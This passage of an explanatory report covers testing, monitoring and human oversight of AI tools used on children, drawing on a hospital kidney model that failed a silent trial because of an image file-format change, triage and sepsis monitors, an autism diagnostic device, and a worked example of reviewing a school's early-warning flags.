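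Two other documents are more specific but not binding. In 2021, the UN committee that monitors the Convention issued General Comment No. 25 on children's rights in the digital environment, which courts may consult. In December 2025, UNICEF published the third version of its *Guidance on AI and children*, with 10 requirements for governments and companies. One of these is transparency, explainability and accountability towards children, which supports giving Lena an explanation that she can understand herself. She would have no claim under the guidance if the school ignored this requirement, but a public body could include the requirements in its contract when it buys software, which would bind the supplier.

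## How can a clinical system be tested before it affects a child?

Few of these laws require a hospital to show that software works on its own young patients, so hospitals largely choose their own tests. Testing on past records is a useful start, but software that does well on them can perform far worse on live data. A silent trial, which hides the output from the staff treating the patients, can reveal this at little risk. It can't show how staff would respond to the output or whether children would do better. Hospitals need a trial in which staff see the output to find that out.

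### A kidney model that flagged every scan

Some babies have hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Many get better on their own, but others have an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat ultrasounds every three to six months for several years. They may also order a test that involves radiation, a needle in a vein and a catheter. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes a SickKids model that could spare some babies these tests by using two ultrasound images of a kidney to predict whether the child will need surgery.

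The team had 1,643 past kidney scans from 294 patients and tested the model on a random fifth of them. The AUROC was 0.90, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. Then, from August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients without showing the predictions to the patients' doctors. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged all 523 scans, although only 136 showed kidneys that needed surgery.

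The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave practically every scan the same score. Sensitivity rose from 92% to 100%, which would have looked like an improvement on its own. If the hospital had used the model in its clinics, doctors would probably have noticed that it flagged every baby, but some babies might have had invasive tests before then.

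### How the team found the cause

Kwong and colleagues found three differences between the old and new scans, making this a case of dataset shift. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustments.

The team tested each explanation by changing the model or its data and running it again on the same 523 scans.

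| Version | AUROC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0% |
| Age and side added as inputs | 0.51 | 0% |
| Same, with every age set to zero | 0.57 | 0.5% |
| Same, with every side set to zero | 0.54 | 0.5% |
| Images saved again as JPEG files, with age and side | 0.85 | 32% |
| Images saved again as JPEG files, without age and side | 0.84 | 26% |

Allowing for age and side barely helped, so neither could be the main cause. The old images had been JPEG files, which lose some fine detail when compressed, while the new ones were PNG files, which don't. Putting the PNG files through the same processing steps wasn't enough. The model recovered only when the team also saved the processed images as JPEG files and loaded them again. Kwong and colleagues don't say exactly which difference between the formats mattered.

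The original test couldn't have revealed this fault because it used a random fifth of the old scans, which were in the same format as the rest. The file type wouldn't have misled a doctor looking at the ultrasound, so people had little reason to suspect it.

The team had used the new scans to find the solution, so good results on those scans were no longer strong evidence that the model worked. They retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without them.

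Of the 75 scans that showed obstructed kidneys, the version without age and side flagged 74. It also flagged about 305 of the other 636, so only about one flag in five was right. But just one of the roughly 330 unflagged scans showed an obstructed kidney. The model is therefore much better at identifying babies who may be able to avoid invasive tests than at identifying those who need surgery. This is because the team chose a threshold that aimed for 90% sensitivity, since missing an obstructed kidney could do serious harm.

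### Subgroups, heat maps and families

Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group where they could measure it, which they took as support for the model's safety. But only six of the obstructed scans came from girls, and only one came from a child with swelling on both sides. The model caught all six of the girls' scans, but its true sensitivity for girls could plausibly be as low as 54%. The paper gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100% because its method of resampling the data can't produce a miss when the data contains none.

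The paper reports specificity above 50% in all groups, but its results show 48% for swelling on the left, compared with 60% on the right. The postal codes are also a weak measure of poverty, because the team grouped them by first letter, and the letter M covers all of Toronto, including its richest and poorest streets.

The software shows doctors a heat map beside each prediction, which may help them notice when a prediction is based on something outside the kidney. The team describes finding the fault by comparing the old data with the new and testing possible causes, and doesn't mention the maps. A change of file format affects the whole image, so a map of its most influential region would be a poor way to detect the problem.

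The hospital also gave families a questionnaire after their visits. Of the 44 who replied, 34 said their top priority was knowing whether the child would need surgery, which is what the model predicts. Sixty-eight percent supported the use of AI in their care. The others worried that it would replace their relationship with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it. Nobody had validated the questionnaire, and 44 replies can't represent all the hospital's families, but the answers gave the team specific worries to address before a live trial.

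### Would the kidney model work elsewhere?

A silent trial tests a model only at the site where it takes place. *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis* (Khondker, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of the model on patients from Stanford and Philadelphia as well as Toronto. Its main question was whether scans from several visits would improve the predictions, and it found no significant benefit over a single scan. Families might therefore get a useful prediction without years of scans.

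The share of patients who had surgery was 12% in Toronto, 5% at Stanford and 67% in Philadelphia. Some of this difference probably reflects which patients the researchers included, but surgeons may also have different reasons for operating. The model learned from whether patients had surgery, not from a direct measurement of obstruction, so in another city it might predict what a Toronto surgeon would do, which isn't necessarily what the child needs. Khondker and colleagues say their findings shouldn't extend beyond their own hospital, and nobody should use the model to discharge a child or recommend surgery without clinical expertise.

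### Ordering tests before a doctor arrives

SickKids' triage models would act more independently, because they would order tests without waiting for a doctor's approval. Singh and colleagues used data from 77,219 visits between July 2018 and June 2019. They trained the models on the earliest 55% of visits, tuned them on the next 15% and tested them on the last 30%. Testing on later patients is more realistic than testing on a random sample, because a hospital always uses a model on patients who arrive after its training data ends. But all the data came from one hospital in one year, before the pandemic.

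The researchers trained the models to predict diagnoses instead of test orders because doctors differ in how readily they order tests, and a model trained on orders would have learned their habits.

Even with thresholds set high to avoid needless tests, the urine model would still identify 30% of the 9,631 visits in which the child had a urine test or a related diagnosis, or about 2,900 a year. About 270 other children would have a urine test that doctors had not ordered for similar children in the past. This would increase urine testing by only about 3%, although some of these children might need a catheter.

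The urine model misses 70% of cases, but this is much less worrying because unflagged children still get ordinary care. That holds only if staff don't treat the lack of an order as a sign that the child is well. These children's care could also slow down if automatic orders filled the ultrasound department's schedule.

The expected time savings need more scrutiny. On average, doctors ordered urine tests 183 minutes after triage, and Singh and colleagues treat this as the potential reduction in waiting. SickKids expects the models to save patients an average of two to three hours in the department. But suppose a child waits three hours for a doctor, who orders a test that takes one hour. If the software orders it at triage, the result is ready when the doctor arrives, and the child goes home one hour earlier, not three. The child would save three hours only if the test took at least that long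 or the doctor came sooner. The researchers acknowledge that many factors affect how quickly patients move through the department, and planned to study the actual savings.

### Why did the visit number matter?

Singh and colleagues published plots of the 20 inputs, out of 6,513, that most influenced each model, as measured by Shapley values. Most of these inputs make medical sense, but the plots also include the visit number, which the hospital's records system assigns in order of arrival.

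A visit number could help a model predict an illness such as appendicitis without causing it, because later visits have higher numbers and some illnesses are seasonal. The number could also reflect changes during the year in how staff recorded symptoms or chose diagnoses. The models already had the date and time of triage, so it isn't clear what the number added.

The number is risky because every patient after launch would have a higher one than any in the training data, and the gap would widen each year. The models performed well on the later visits in the test, so the number evidently didn't make them fail within a few months. But that is weak evidence of how they would perform three years later, or after a new records system restarted the numbering.

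A reviewer should ask the developers to retrain the models without the number and compare the results. If accuracy barely changes, there is no reason to keep the number. The reviewer could also run the same child's record with this year's number and with one from two years later. If the software orders an X-ray in only one case, something is wrong. The published study doesn't report such a test, though the hospital may have removed the number since. The explanation was useful because it pointed to a possible weakness that the AUROC didn't show, but the reviewer still needs an experiment to find out whether that weakness matters.

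### Is the triage system in use?

In March 2025, Robert Greer, the technical director of the hospital's AI programme, said that most of its emergency triage models were in silent trials and should be in clinical use by early 2026, according to *SickKids gets ready to deploy their new AI apps developed in-house* (2025). One already in use alerts the psychiatric team when a child seems to be having a mental health crisis. The kidney model was still in development.

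There is no public evidence that SickKids has begun ordering tests automatically, though it may have done so without an announcement. In March 2026, the hospital reported that AI tools in its emergency department were helping clinicians identify patients' needs earlier, but it didn't mention software that orders tests by itself. The other AI news it published in the first half of 2026 was about predicting vomiting after chemotherapy and finding patients who might benefit from a genetic test before taking medication. In October, BetaKit's *Families of Wes Hall, Patsy Anderson make $3-million donation* reported that the programme's co-lead, Devin Singh, expected new funding to help move algorithms from research into everyday care.

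A delay isn't necessarily a bad sign. Greer said the "vast majority" of models the hospital builds for clinical problems will fail, and a silent trial is a good place for them to fail.

### What a silent trial can't show

Staff don't see the software's output during a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether they would follow, ignore or misunderstand it. Once they can see it, a nurse might stop looking closely at children the software hasn't flagged, or a doctor might trust a warning about a kidney because it comes with a persuasive heat map.

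A silent trial also can't show whether a correct prediction would help. If doctors already know which babies need surgery, even a perfect prediction may change nothing. Ashour and El-Banna, who reviewed AI triage for patients of all ages, conclude that a good AUROC doesn't establish that patients will do better or that a system is ready for use.

Some evidence from live use is encouraging. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a triage tool that nurses could see. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. These results are important for a hospital, but faster visits don't necessarily improve patients' health.

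### A score that may have saved premature babies

The best example of a trial that measured patients' outcomes predates the current interest in AI. It tested HeRO (heart rate observation), a monitor for premature babies. These babies can die within hours of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before a baby looks ill, the heart rate may vary less than usual and slow down briefly from time to time. Every hour, HeRO turns these patterns into a score that compares the baby's risk of sepsis over the next day with the average, so a score of 2 means twice the average risk. HeRO doesn't list the reasons for a baby's score.

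*Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates* (Randall Moorman and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of the monitor on 3,003 babies who weighed less than 1.5 kilograms at birth, in nine US intensive care units. The monitor scored every baby, but staff could see the scores of only a randomly chosen half. The other half were in effect in a silent trial, which made them a good comparison group. The researchers didn't tell staff how to respond to a high score.

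Of the babies whose scores were hidden, 10.2% died, compared with 8.1% of those whose scores staff could see. If the difference is real, showing the score saved one life for every 48 babies. Babies whose scores were visible also had about 10% more blood cultures, which matters because very small babies have little blood to spare.

There are reasons to be cautious about the lower death rate. The trial's main outcome was how many of the following 120 days a baby spent alive and off a ventilator, not deaths. That number rose from 93.6 to 95.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate ran from 1% to 39%, so the true benefit may be very small. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the company that sells the monitor.

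Later analyses strengthened the case somewhat. Karen Fairchild and colleagues (2013), in *Septicemia Mortality Reduction in Neonates in a Heart Rate Characteristics Monitoring Trial*, found that 11.8% of babies with visible scores died within 30 days of a confirmed bloodstream infection, compared with 19.6% of those with hidden scores. The difference is consistent with the score prompting staff to treat infections earlier, but the data came from the same trial, so the finding isn't independent confirmation. A follow-up of the smallest babies at about two years of age found no significant difference in the combined rate of death and disability. At a hospital that used the monitor routinely, Sarah Coggins and colleagues (2016) found that most high scores were unrelated to a bloodstream infection. Nobody appears to have repeated the original trial on a similar scale.

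The HeRO trial still supports the view that a score can help without case-by-case reasons. Nurses and doctors could examine the baby, take blood and decide for themselves, so a high score only had to prompt them to look sooner. The trial didn't compare scores with and without reasons, so it can't show that reasons would have been useless. It is also weak evidence about software that acts alone, as the triage models would.

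### Software that declines to answer

Another way to limit errors is to have software give no definite result when the information is inconclusive. Canvas Dx, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2021, helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to nearly six years whose development worries a parent or doctor. It combines questionnaires from a parent and a doctor with a trained analyst's answers about two home videos of the child, and gives a positive, negative or indeterminate result.

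*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder* (Megerian et al., 2022) compared the device's results with specialists' diagnoses of 425 children. The device gave a positive or negative result for only 135 of them (31.8%) and no answer for the rest. Among those 135, its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 78.9%.

| Result | Autism | No autism |
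|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 |

The software gave an answer for 64 autistic children and missed one of them. But specialists diagnosed autism in about 29% of all the children, or roughly 123, so the software identified only about half of the autistic children. Nearly all the others got no result. A parent who hears "98%" before the assessment could easily expect the software to identify far more autistic children than it does.

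Giving no result can still be sensible. Families often wait many months for a specialist, and a child with a clear positive result may get help sooner. A child without a result joins the usual queue and loses little, as long as the doctor makes the referral straight away. Like SickKids' triage models, the device depends on ordinary care being available for everyone else. The company's researchers later reported that adjusted thresholds would give about two-thirds of children a result.

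Hospitals that use such a system should publish the share of children who get no result and check who those children are. If the software gave results for most boys but few girls, it could look equally accurate for both and still mainly help boys.

### Which tests should come first?

A sensible sequence of tests exposes as few children as possible to faults that an earlier test could have found. Researchers have agreed on standards for what a study must disclose at several of these stages.

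| Stage | What the hospital can learn | Reporting standard |
|---|---|---|
| Past records, testing on the latest patients | Whether predictions are accurate for similar patients | TRIPOD+AI |
| Silent trial | Whether the model works with live data, by age group and machine | No dedicated standard when Kwong and colleagues wrote |
| Simulated cases, then limited live use | Whether staff understand the output and override mistakes | DECIDE-AI for live use |
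| Randomised trial | Whether children do better | SPIRIT-AI for the plan, CONSORT-AI for the results |

The standards make it easier to find weaknesses, but a study can follow one perfectly and report that its model is useless. They also don't set a minimum for how well a model must perform.

SickKids could run the randomised stage fairly cheaply for urine tests. The software would flag about 3,200 children a year. The hospital could let it order the test for a random half and give the other half ordinary care. After a year, it could compare how long each group stayed, how many children had an unnecessary catheter and how many came back with an untreated infection. Singh and colleagues rightly planned to test how staff and patients interact with the software before running a clinical trial with some patients.

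For rare conditions, one hospital may never see enough children for a randomised trial. Several hospitals could pool their patients, or they could introduce the software on different dates, in random order, and compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting.

### Is the system ready for children?

Sezgin and Boch's paediatric checklist covers seven areas: ethics and governance, representative data, validation, workflow, cost, use in places with few resources, and transparent reporting. Developers should report results separately for newborns, infants, older children and adolescents if the system will be used for them. They should also test the system at other hospitals and find out when clinicians, and where relevant parents and adolescents, misunderstand it or rely on it too much. Families should have a seat on the committee that oversees it.

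The checklist has no pass marks. The kidney team could tick the box for subgroup analysis with only six obstructed scans from girls. A hospital therefore has to set its own minimum, such as 50 true cases in an age group before it claims a model works for that group. If it can't find 50, it can pool data with other hospitals or restrict the model to the ages it has tested.

Checking performance by age group isn't enough either. ReachMD's *AI Driven Triage in Pediatric Emergency Departments* (2026) summarises a review that found uneven performance among infants, children with complex chronic conditions, those with mental health problems and those whose complaints weren't in English. The last group needs particular attention at SickKids, where the triage models use the nurse's written notes. If a family speaks little English, the note may be shorter and may give the software less information.

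### Monitoring after launch

The kidney model's failure shows why hospitals should monitor how often a model flags scans, as well as its accuracy. Doctors may not know for months whether a baby needs surgery, but the share of scans flagged is available the same day. In the original test, the model would have flagged about two in five scans. At that rate, the chance of ten unrelated babies in a row being flagged is about one in 10,000, so counting flags could have revealed the problem within the first clinics.

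Faults that affect only some of the data are harder to catch. If only one of the hospital's ultrasound machines had started producing PNG files, the overall share of flags might have risen only slightly. The hospital should therefore count flags separately by machine and age group, and check each file's format before the model uses it.

Accuracy is also harder to measure once staff can see the output. If a surgeon operates partly because the model flagged a baby, the operation will make the flag look correct. The problem is even worse for the triage models. In the original study, a flag counted as correct if the child had the test, but after launch every flagged child would have it. The hospital could judge flags by the diagnosis alone, or keep giving a small random share of flagged children ordinary care for comparison.

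Updates need testing too, because a new version may correct one error and introduce another. Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet published a framework for this, called AEGIS, in October 2026, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. It uses rules set in advance to recommend approving a new version, approving it with conditions, sending it for clinical review or rejecting it. Manufacturers and regulators still make the final decision. A separate alarm warns when the version already in use needs checking. The researchers tried the framework on past data about sepsis and on brain scans, so it still needs testing in a working hospital.

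### When to switch it off

Sezgin and Boch recommend that, before using a system, hospitals set criteria for retiring it, including falling performance, new treatment guidelines, unfair results and a change of supplier. Hospitals can agree on these much more easily before staff depend on the software. For the SickKids systems, the rules might look like this.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Ten children in a row get a flag | Switch the model off and check its data |
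| New ultrasound machine, file format or records system | Return to a silent trial until the model passes again |
| Sensitivity in one age group falls below the agreed minimum | Stop using the model for that age group |
| Needless catheters exceed the agreed limit | Stop automatic urine orders |
| Treatment guidelines change | Review the model before the new guidelines take effect |

The senior doctor or nurse on duty should be able to switch the software off without waiting for a committee to meet. Switching it off is safe only if staff can manage without it. Under the triage design, most children would still go through ordinary care every day, so staff would stay in practice. A hospital whose software sorted every patient would need to rehearse working without it.

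## How can a school or public agency design oversight and check that it works?

Before a school buys software to find struggling pupils, it should work out what help it can offer them and how many cases its staff can check. Once the software is in use, the school also has to test its reviewers, because how often they overrule the software doesn't show whether they do so in the right cases. Most of the advice on how to do this is sensible but untested.

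Suppose a secondary school with 1,000 pupils is considering a tool that scores every pupil each Monday, using attendance, marks and behaviour records. The tool flags the 60 pupils with the highest scores for extra support. All the figures about this school are invented.

### What to find out before buying

Flagging a pupil is useful only if help follows. A list of 60 pupils is the right length if the school's mentoring programme has 60 places. If it has only 20, the other 40 pupils are labelled but not helped, and the school might do better to spend the money on another mentor. A shortage of effective help seems to have been the main obstacle in Wisconsin.

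The school should also check whether it could find the same pupils without software. In October, it could ask tutors to name 60 pupils they are worried about, and use a simple rule to pick the 60 with the most absences and failed courses. The software would make a third list, which staff wouldn't see. Tutors have to name pupils in October because by June they will know who failed. If 100 pupils have failed at least two courses by then, the school could count how many of them were on each list.

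| Method | Pupils named in October | Failed two or more courses by June |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 | 33 |
| Simple rule | 60 | 30 |
| Tutors | 60 | 27 |

The software did best, but 27 of its 33 pupils were also on the rule's list. If the school replaced the rule with the software, it would find six more pupils but miss three who were on the rule's list. The tutors did worst, yet 12 of their 27 pupils were on neither of the other lists. The school might therefore gain more by using the rule and letting tutors add names than by buying the software. The comparison may also understate how well the tutors did, because they would probably help the pupils they were worried about, and some of those pupils would then pass.

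A real vocational school in Helsinki might face a similar choice with AI-HOKS, a system meant to identify students who need support. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, a plan for the system from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recommends that teachers feel free to offer support to students the software hasn't identified. In the invented school, this would protect the 12 pupils whom only the tutors noticed.

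### Three kinds of impact assessment

An impact assessment sets out in advance whom a system could harm and how the organisation will prevent that harm. A data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data, covers why the school needs the data and how it will protect the people concerned. A fundamental rights impact assessment is broader and covers rights such as privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and due process (Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). A child rights impact assessment is based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, so it also covers the child's best interests, education and development, and whether children have had a say.

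| Assessment | A problem it could reveal in the school's plan |
|---|---|
| Data protection | The supplier wants to keep behaviour records after pupils leave |
| Fundamental rights | The software wrongly flags disabled pupils more often, and their families have nowhere to complain |
| Child rights | Pupils would miss art lessons for mentoring, and some would rather struggle than let classmates see them go |

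The three overlap, and a school could combine them in one document. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025) advises schools to do the first two before using a high-risk system. This guidance comes from a working group of the European Digital Education Hub, an EU-funded online community, and gives only the authors' views. In its non-binding 2021 comment on the digital environment, the UN committee called on governments to require child rights assessments for their own laws and decisions.

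Methods for child rights impact assessments vary, but staff usually begin by describing the plan and every group of children it could affect, which here includes the pupils the software doesn't flag. They then collect evidence about the likely effects and ask children for their views, especially those it could harm most. The school might talk to disabled pupils and to pupils who have already had mentoring. Staff compare the plan with the alternatives, including having no software, and change it where necessary. They then publish their conclusions and set a date to check whether those conclusions were right.

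Consulting children doesn't guarantee that their views will shape the system. Saha and colleagues describe projects in which decisions went back to the engineers when participants lacked the technical knowledge or energy to keep up. Young people also sometimes proposed punitive surveillance. The researchers recommend checking that the finished system meets the participants' requirements. A school could do this by showing the same pupils the final letters and screens.

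Nobody seems to have published a study of whether child rights impact assessments change what schools or agencies deploy. Analysis alone may not change anything, since schools in Wisconsin kept receiving the scores after the state's education department analysed its false alarms by race. An assessment would be more likely to affect the decision if it stated in advance which findings would stop the purchase, and if it was signed by someone other than the person who wanted to buy the software.

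### How many flags can staff check?

Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes: four to read the pupil's record, six to talk to the tutor, and five to decide and write down the reasons. Two heads of year each have three hours a week for this work, so together they have six hours, enough for 24 reviews. Reviewing all 60 flags would take 15 hours.

| Flags a week | Minutes for each | What the reviewer can do |
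|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15 | Read the record, talk to the tutor and decide |
| 40 | 9 | Read the record and decide |
| 60 | 6 | Skim the record and decide |
| 120 | 3 | Look at the flag and sign |

At 25 flags, the reviewer starts to sign off without properly checking, well before she stops reading the records. She first has to drop the conversation with the tutor, which would give her information the software doesn't have.

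The school can keep to 24 reviews without ignoring anyone, because most of the flagged pupils will be the same from week to week. If 12 of the 60 are new, the heads of year can review all of those and eight of the 48 continuing flags, reaching each continuing flag every six weeks. That leaves four reviews for unflagged pupils chosen at random. The first week would still need 15 hours, since every flag would be new.

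Over a 36-week school year, the random checks would cover 144 pupils. If the software misses 67 of the 940 unflagged pupils, as it did in the October comparison, the checks would find about 10 of them. That is enough to show that the software misses many pupils, but the checks would not find most of the 67.

The 15 minutes per review is a guess, so a school should time some real reviews before it decides how many flags to accept. A public agency can do the same calculation. With 500 flags a week, it would need 125 hours of review time, or just over four people who each spend 30 hours a week reviewing flags.

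Managers then have to protect that time. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that, between 2016 and 2019, sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper review. Software can also create more work than an organisation can handle. Social-service professionals in research reviewed by Saha and colleagues warned that detecting more problems could leave services with obligations they lacked the resources to meet.

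### What the reviewer should see, and in what order

Ideally, a reviewer would judge each pupil before knowing what the software had concluded. This is difficult when 20 of the 24 pupils on her list are there because of a flag. The tutors can provide a more independent opinion if the school asks them once a term, before anyone sees the software's list, which pupils they are worried about. The screen could then show the reviewer information in this order:

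1. The pupil's attendance, marks and current support, with reasons for absences, dates and any gaps in the data.
2. The tutor's earlier opinion and anything the tutor has learned since.
3. A box for the reviewer's provisional decision.
4. The software's score, its main reasons and the share of past flags that were right.
5. A box for the final decision and the reason for it, whether or not she agrees with the software.

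The software's reasons come late because they can make a wrong output more persuasive. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also warns that even the colours on a screen can encourage people to accept a result hastily, which is a reason not to put a red mark beside a pupil's name.

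A second reviewer can catch some of the first one's mistakes, either by checking the first decision or by judging the case without seeing that decision. The EDPS notes that separate judgements reduce the first reviewer's influence on the second, but they double the time needed. The school could ask for a separate second opinion on two cases a week, chosen at random from those where the first reviewer agreed with the software and those where she didn't.

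### The power to say no

A head of year should be able to reject a flag without anyone's approval. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines for doing so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

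Someone in the school must also be able to turn the software off. The Berkman Klein Center recommends building AI-HOKS so that staff can remove the AI without losing their own or their students' access to grades and course lists. A school that can't open its attendance records without the scoring tool will hesitate to switch it off, even when the scores are plainly wrong. Before signing a contract, the school should ask the supplier to demonstrate turning the AI off.

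The Helsinki plan leaves open whether students and parents should be able to opt out of the system. There seems little reason to refuse them when the tool only offers extra support. The tutor could still recommend a pupil for mentoring if the family opted out of the scoring.

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the level of human involvement to the risk. People would supervise low-risk systems and step in when something went wrong, but would take part in individual decisions where a mistake could do serious harm. A school might send invitations to a revision club automatically, while a child-protection agency should have a person review a case before it investigates a family. The proposal helps an organisation decide where to put its reviewers, but it can't show whether they will catch errors.

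### Testing the reviewers

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans at unpredictable times and immediately telling the screeners whether they spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that similar methods could keep reviewers of automated decisions alert. A school could plant wrong flags among the real ones, as long as staff knew that tests took place and no real pupil gained or lost help because of them.

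Heads of year know their pupils, so they would notice an invented one in a test. Anonymous records from another school would solve this but remove the personal knowledge that makes a teacher a good reviewer. The test would then measure only whether she can spot an error in a written record.

The test also needs some correct flags, or a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her score is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. That is precise enough to identify someone who is hardly checking, but not to rank two colleagues.

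Counting overrides is easier, but the count can be very misleading. In the table below, three schools each review 200 flags.

| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Overrides that were right | 9 (90%) | 8 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Wrong flags caught | 9 of 10 | 8 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Right flags rejected | 1 of 190 | 2 of 120 | 40 of 120 |

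Schools A and B both override 5% of flags, but School A has good software and attentive reviewers, while School B's reviewers let through 72 mistakes. Checking whether the overrides were right wouldn't reveal those mistakes, because reviewers who override only the most obvious errors are usually right. The school also needs to know what share of the wrong flags its reviewers caught.

School C's reviewers catch far more errors than School B's, but they also reject the flags of 40 pupils who needed support. School C's mistakes may do more harm if a flag leads to an offer of mentoring, while School B's probably do more harm if it leads to an investigation of a family.

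To fill in such a table, a school has to know which flags were wrong. It could ask two experienced teachers from another school to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the flags or the decisions. It can't rely on exam results, since a flagged pupil may pass because of the mentoring. The teachers will make mistakes too, particularly if the record leaves out something the tutor knew.

The software can also log how long each record is open. If records are typically open for only 40 seconds, reviewers aren't checking the cases properly, but 15 minutes doesn't prove that they are, because a reviewer may leave a record open while doing something else.

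The school should compare errors for different groups of pupils, including pupils the software missed as well as those it wrongly flagged. This is hard when a group has few pupils. Suppose six of 12 flags for disabled pupils are wrong, compared with 30% of flags for everyone else. The true rate for disabled pupils could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%, so the school would need to combine several years of results or pool them with other schools to tell whether the rates differ.

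An unfair standard can also go unnoticed when error rates are equal across groups. Saha and colleagues point out that some systems treat quiet behaviour as a sign of engagement. Such a system could measure quietness perfectly in every group but misjudge who is learning.

### Whether families understand and can object

The school could check whether families understand its letter about a flag by phoning 30 of them at random and asking what they can do if they disagree. If only 12 know that they can refuse the mentoring, the letter needs rewriting. Phoning is better than sending a questionnaire, because people who return questionnaires are probably more likely to have read the letter. However, a parent who knows she can object may still not feel able to.

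Pupils need a separate test, because a parent's answer doesn't show what the child understood. It is better to ask pupils what they would do than how much they trust the software. Saha and colleagues cite a scale of children's trust in AI that didn't reliably measure everything it was meant to. They also report that long explanations can overwhelm children and take up lesson time.

Appeals are another source of evidence, but the figures are easy to misread. Suppose the school writes to 400 families in a year. Four appeal, three succeed, and the average appeal takes six weeks.

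- Four appeals may mean that families are satisfied, or that few of them know they can appeal. It would help to know who appealed. If nobody did from the homes where English is a second language, the low number isn't reassuring.
- Three successes out of four may mean that the reviewers make a lot of mistakes, or that only families with overwhelming evidence go to the trouble of appealing.
- Six weeks may be quick for a public body, but it is too slow if the mentoring lasts for ten.

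These figures also leave out every pupil the software missed. Their families get no letter, so they have nothing to appeal against. The school should let any pupil or parent ask for support, even if the software hasn't flagged the pupil, and count how often these requests reveal a real need. The EDPS recommends feedback forms and a way to report problems anonymously, and says organisations should tell people what has changed as a result.

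### How much of this has anyone tested?

Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies published between 2019 and 2026 and identified 52 kinds of safeguard, from content filters to ways for teachers to contest a system's judgement. Researchers had evaluated only 13 of them (25%). Another 24 (46%) had only been proposed, and most of the rest existed but hadn't been evaluated. Saha and colleagues also paired safeguards with the specific risks they were meant to reduce, and found that only 14 of the 80 pairs (18%) had been evaluated.

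Even these figures may overstate how well the safeguards work, since many of the evaluations measured only technical performance. None of the studies tested a safeguard after users had time to find ways around it.

The review covers only English-language papers from eight conferences and publication series, mainly on how people use computers and on security, so it leaves out much medical and legal research. Trials of early-warning systems in schools would also mostly appear elsewhere. The review's counts are inconsistent too. It gives the total number of risks as both 34 and 36, and the number with no proposed safeguard as both one and five. Its 25% is therefore a rough figure for one field of research, not for every safeguard in use.

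The European guidance for schools also includes some advice with little evidence behind it. Bellas and colleagues say that a good explanation uses plain language, suggests a next step, admits uncertainty and names a contact. They also want suppliers to explain individual results with methods such as SHAP and LIME. Naming a contact is worthwhile whatever the experiments show, because a family can't object without knowing whom to approach. The case for SHAP and LIME is weaker, because hardly anyone has tested whether such explanations help teachers.

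The guidance also contains an error that could mislead a school. In one of its examples, a tool that detects AI-written work wrongly accuses a 16-year-old called Emil of cheating. The guidance states that with 99% recall, one pupil in 100 may be wrongly accused. But 99% recall, also called sensitivity, means that the tool misses one in 100 AI-written essays. It doesn't measure how often the tool accuses pupils who wrote their own work. If 180 pupils wrote their own essays and the tool had a false alarm rate of 10%, it would accuse 18 of them, whatever its recall. A school should therefore ask the supplier for the false alarm rate as well as the recall.

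The paper's practical advice about such tools is still sound. The paper says they make a great many errors, and that schools should either monitor them very carefully or not use them at all.

### Can a small school do any of this?

A village school with 90 pupils and a head teacher who also takes a class can't realistically run a year-long comparison, plant errors and analyse appeals. It could manage to review the flags. If the tool flagged the same share of pupils as in the larger school, there would be about five, and the school could review them in 75 minutes. But it couldn't learn much from its own results. If one of the five flags was wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

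Schools could share the work of impact assessment. If 40 schools each spent 60 hours on their own assessment, the total would be 2,400 hours. If their local authority did one assessment in 60 hours and each school spent four hours adapting it, the total would be 220 hours. Pooling the results would also make it possible to compare groups of pupils. Each school would still have to decide who reviews the flags and what help it can offer, because the support available, such as mentoring, may differ between schools.

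Suppliers could take on more of the work. Bellas and colleagues want them to provide training, clear documentation and evidence that their tools suit different groups of pupils. A contract could also require a log of past decisions, notice before any update and a ban on using pupils' data for other purposes. A small school has little power to negotiate such terms, so this too works better if a local authority buys for many schools. Suppliers benefit when their tools test well, so someone else should check the results. Saha and colleagues describe a proposal for online platforms to fund safety bodies that they don't control, and education authorities could apply the same idea to school software.

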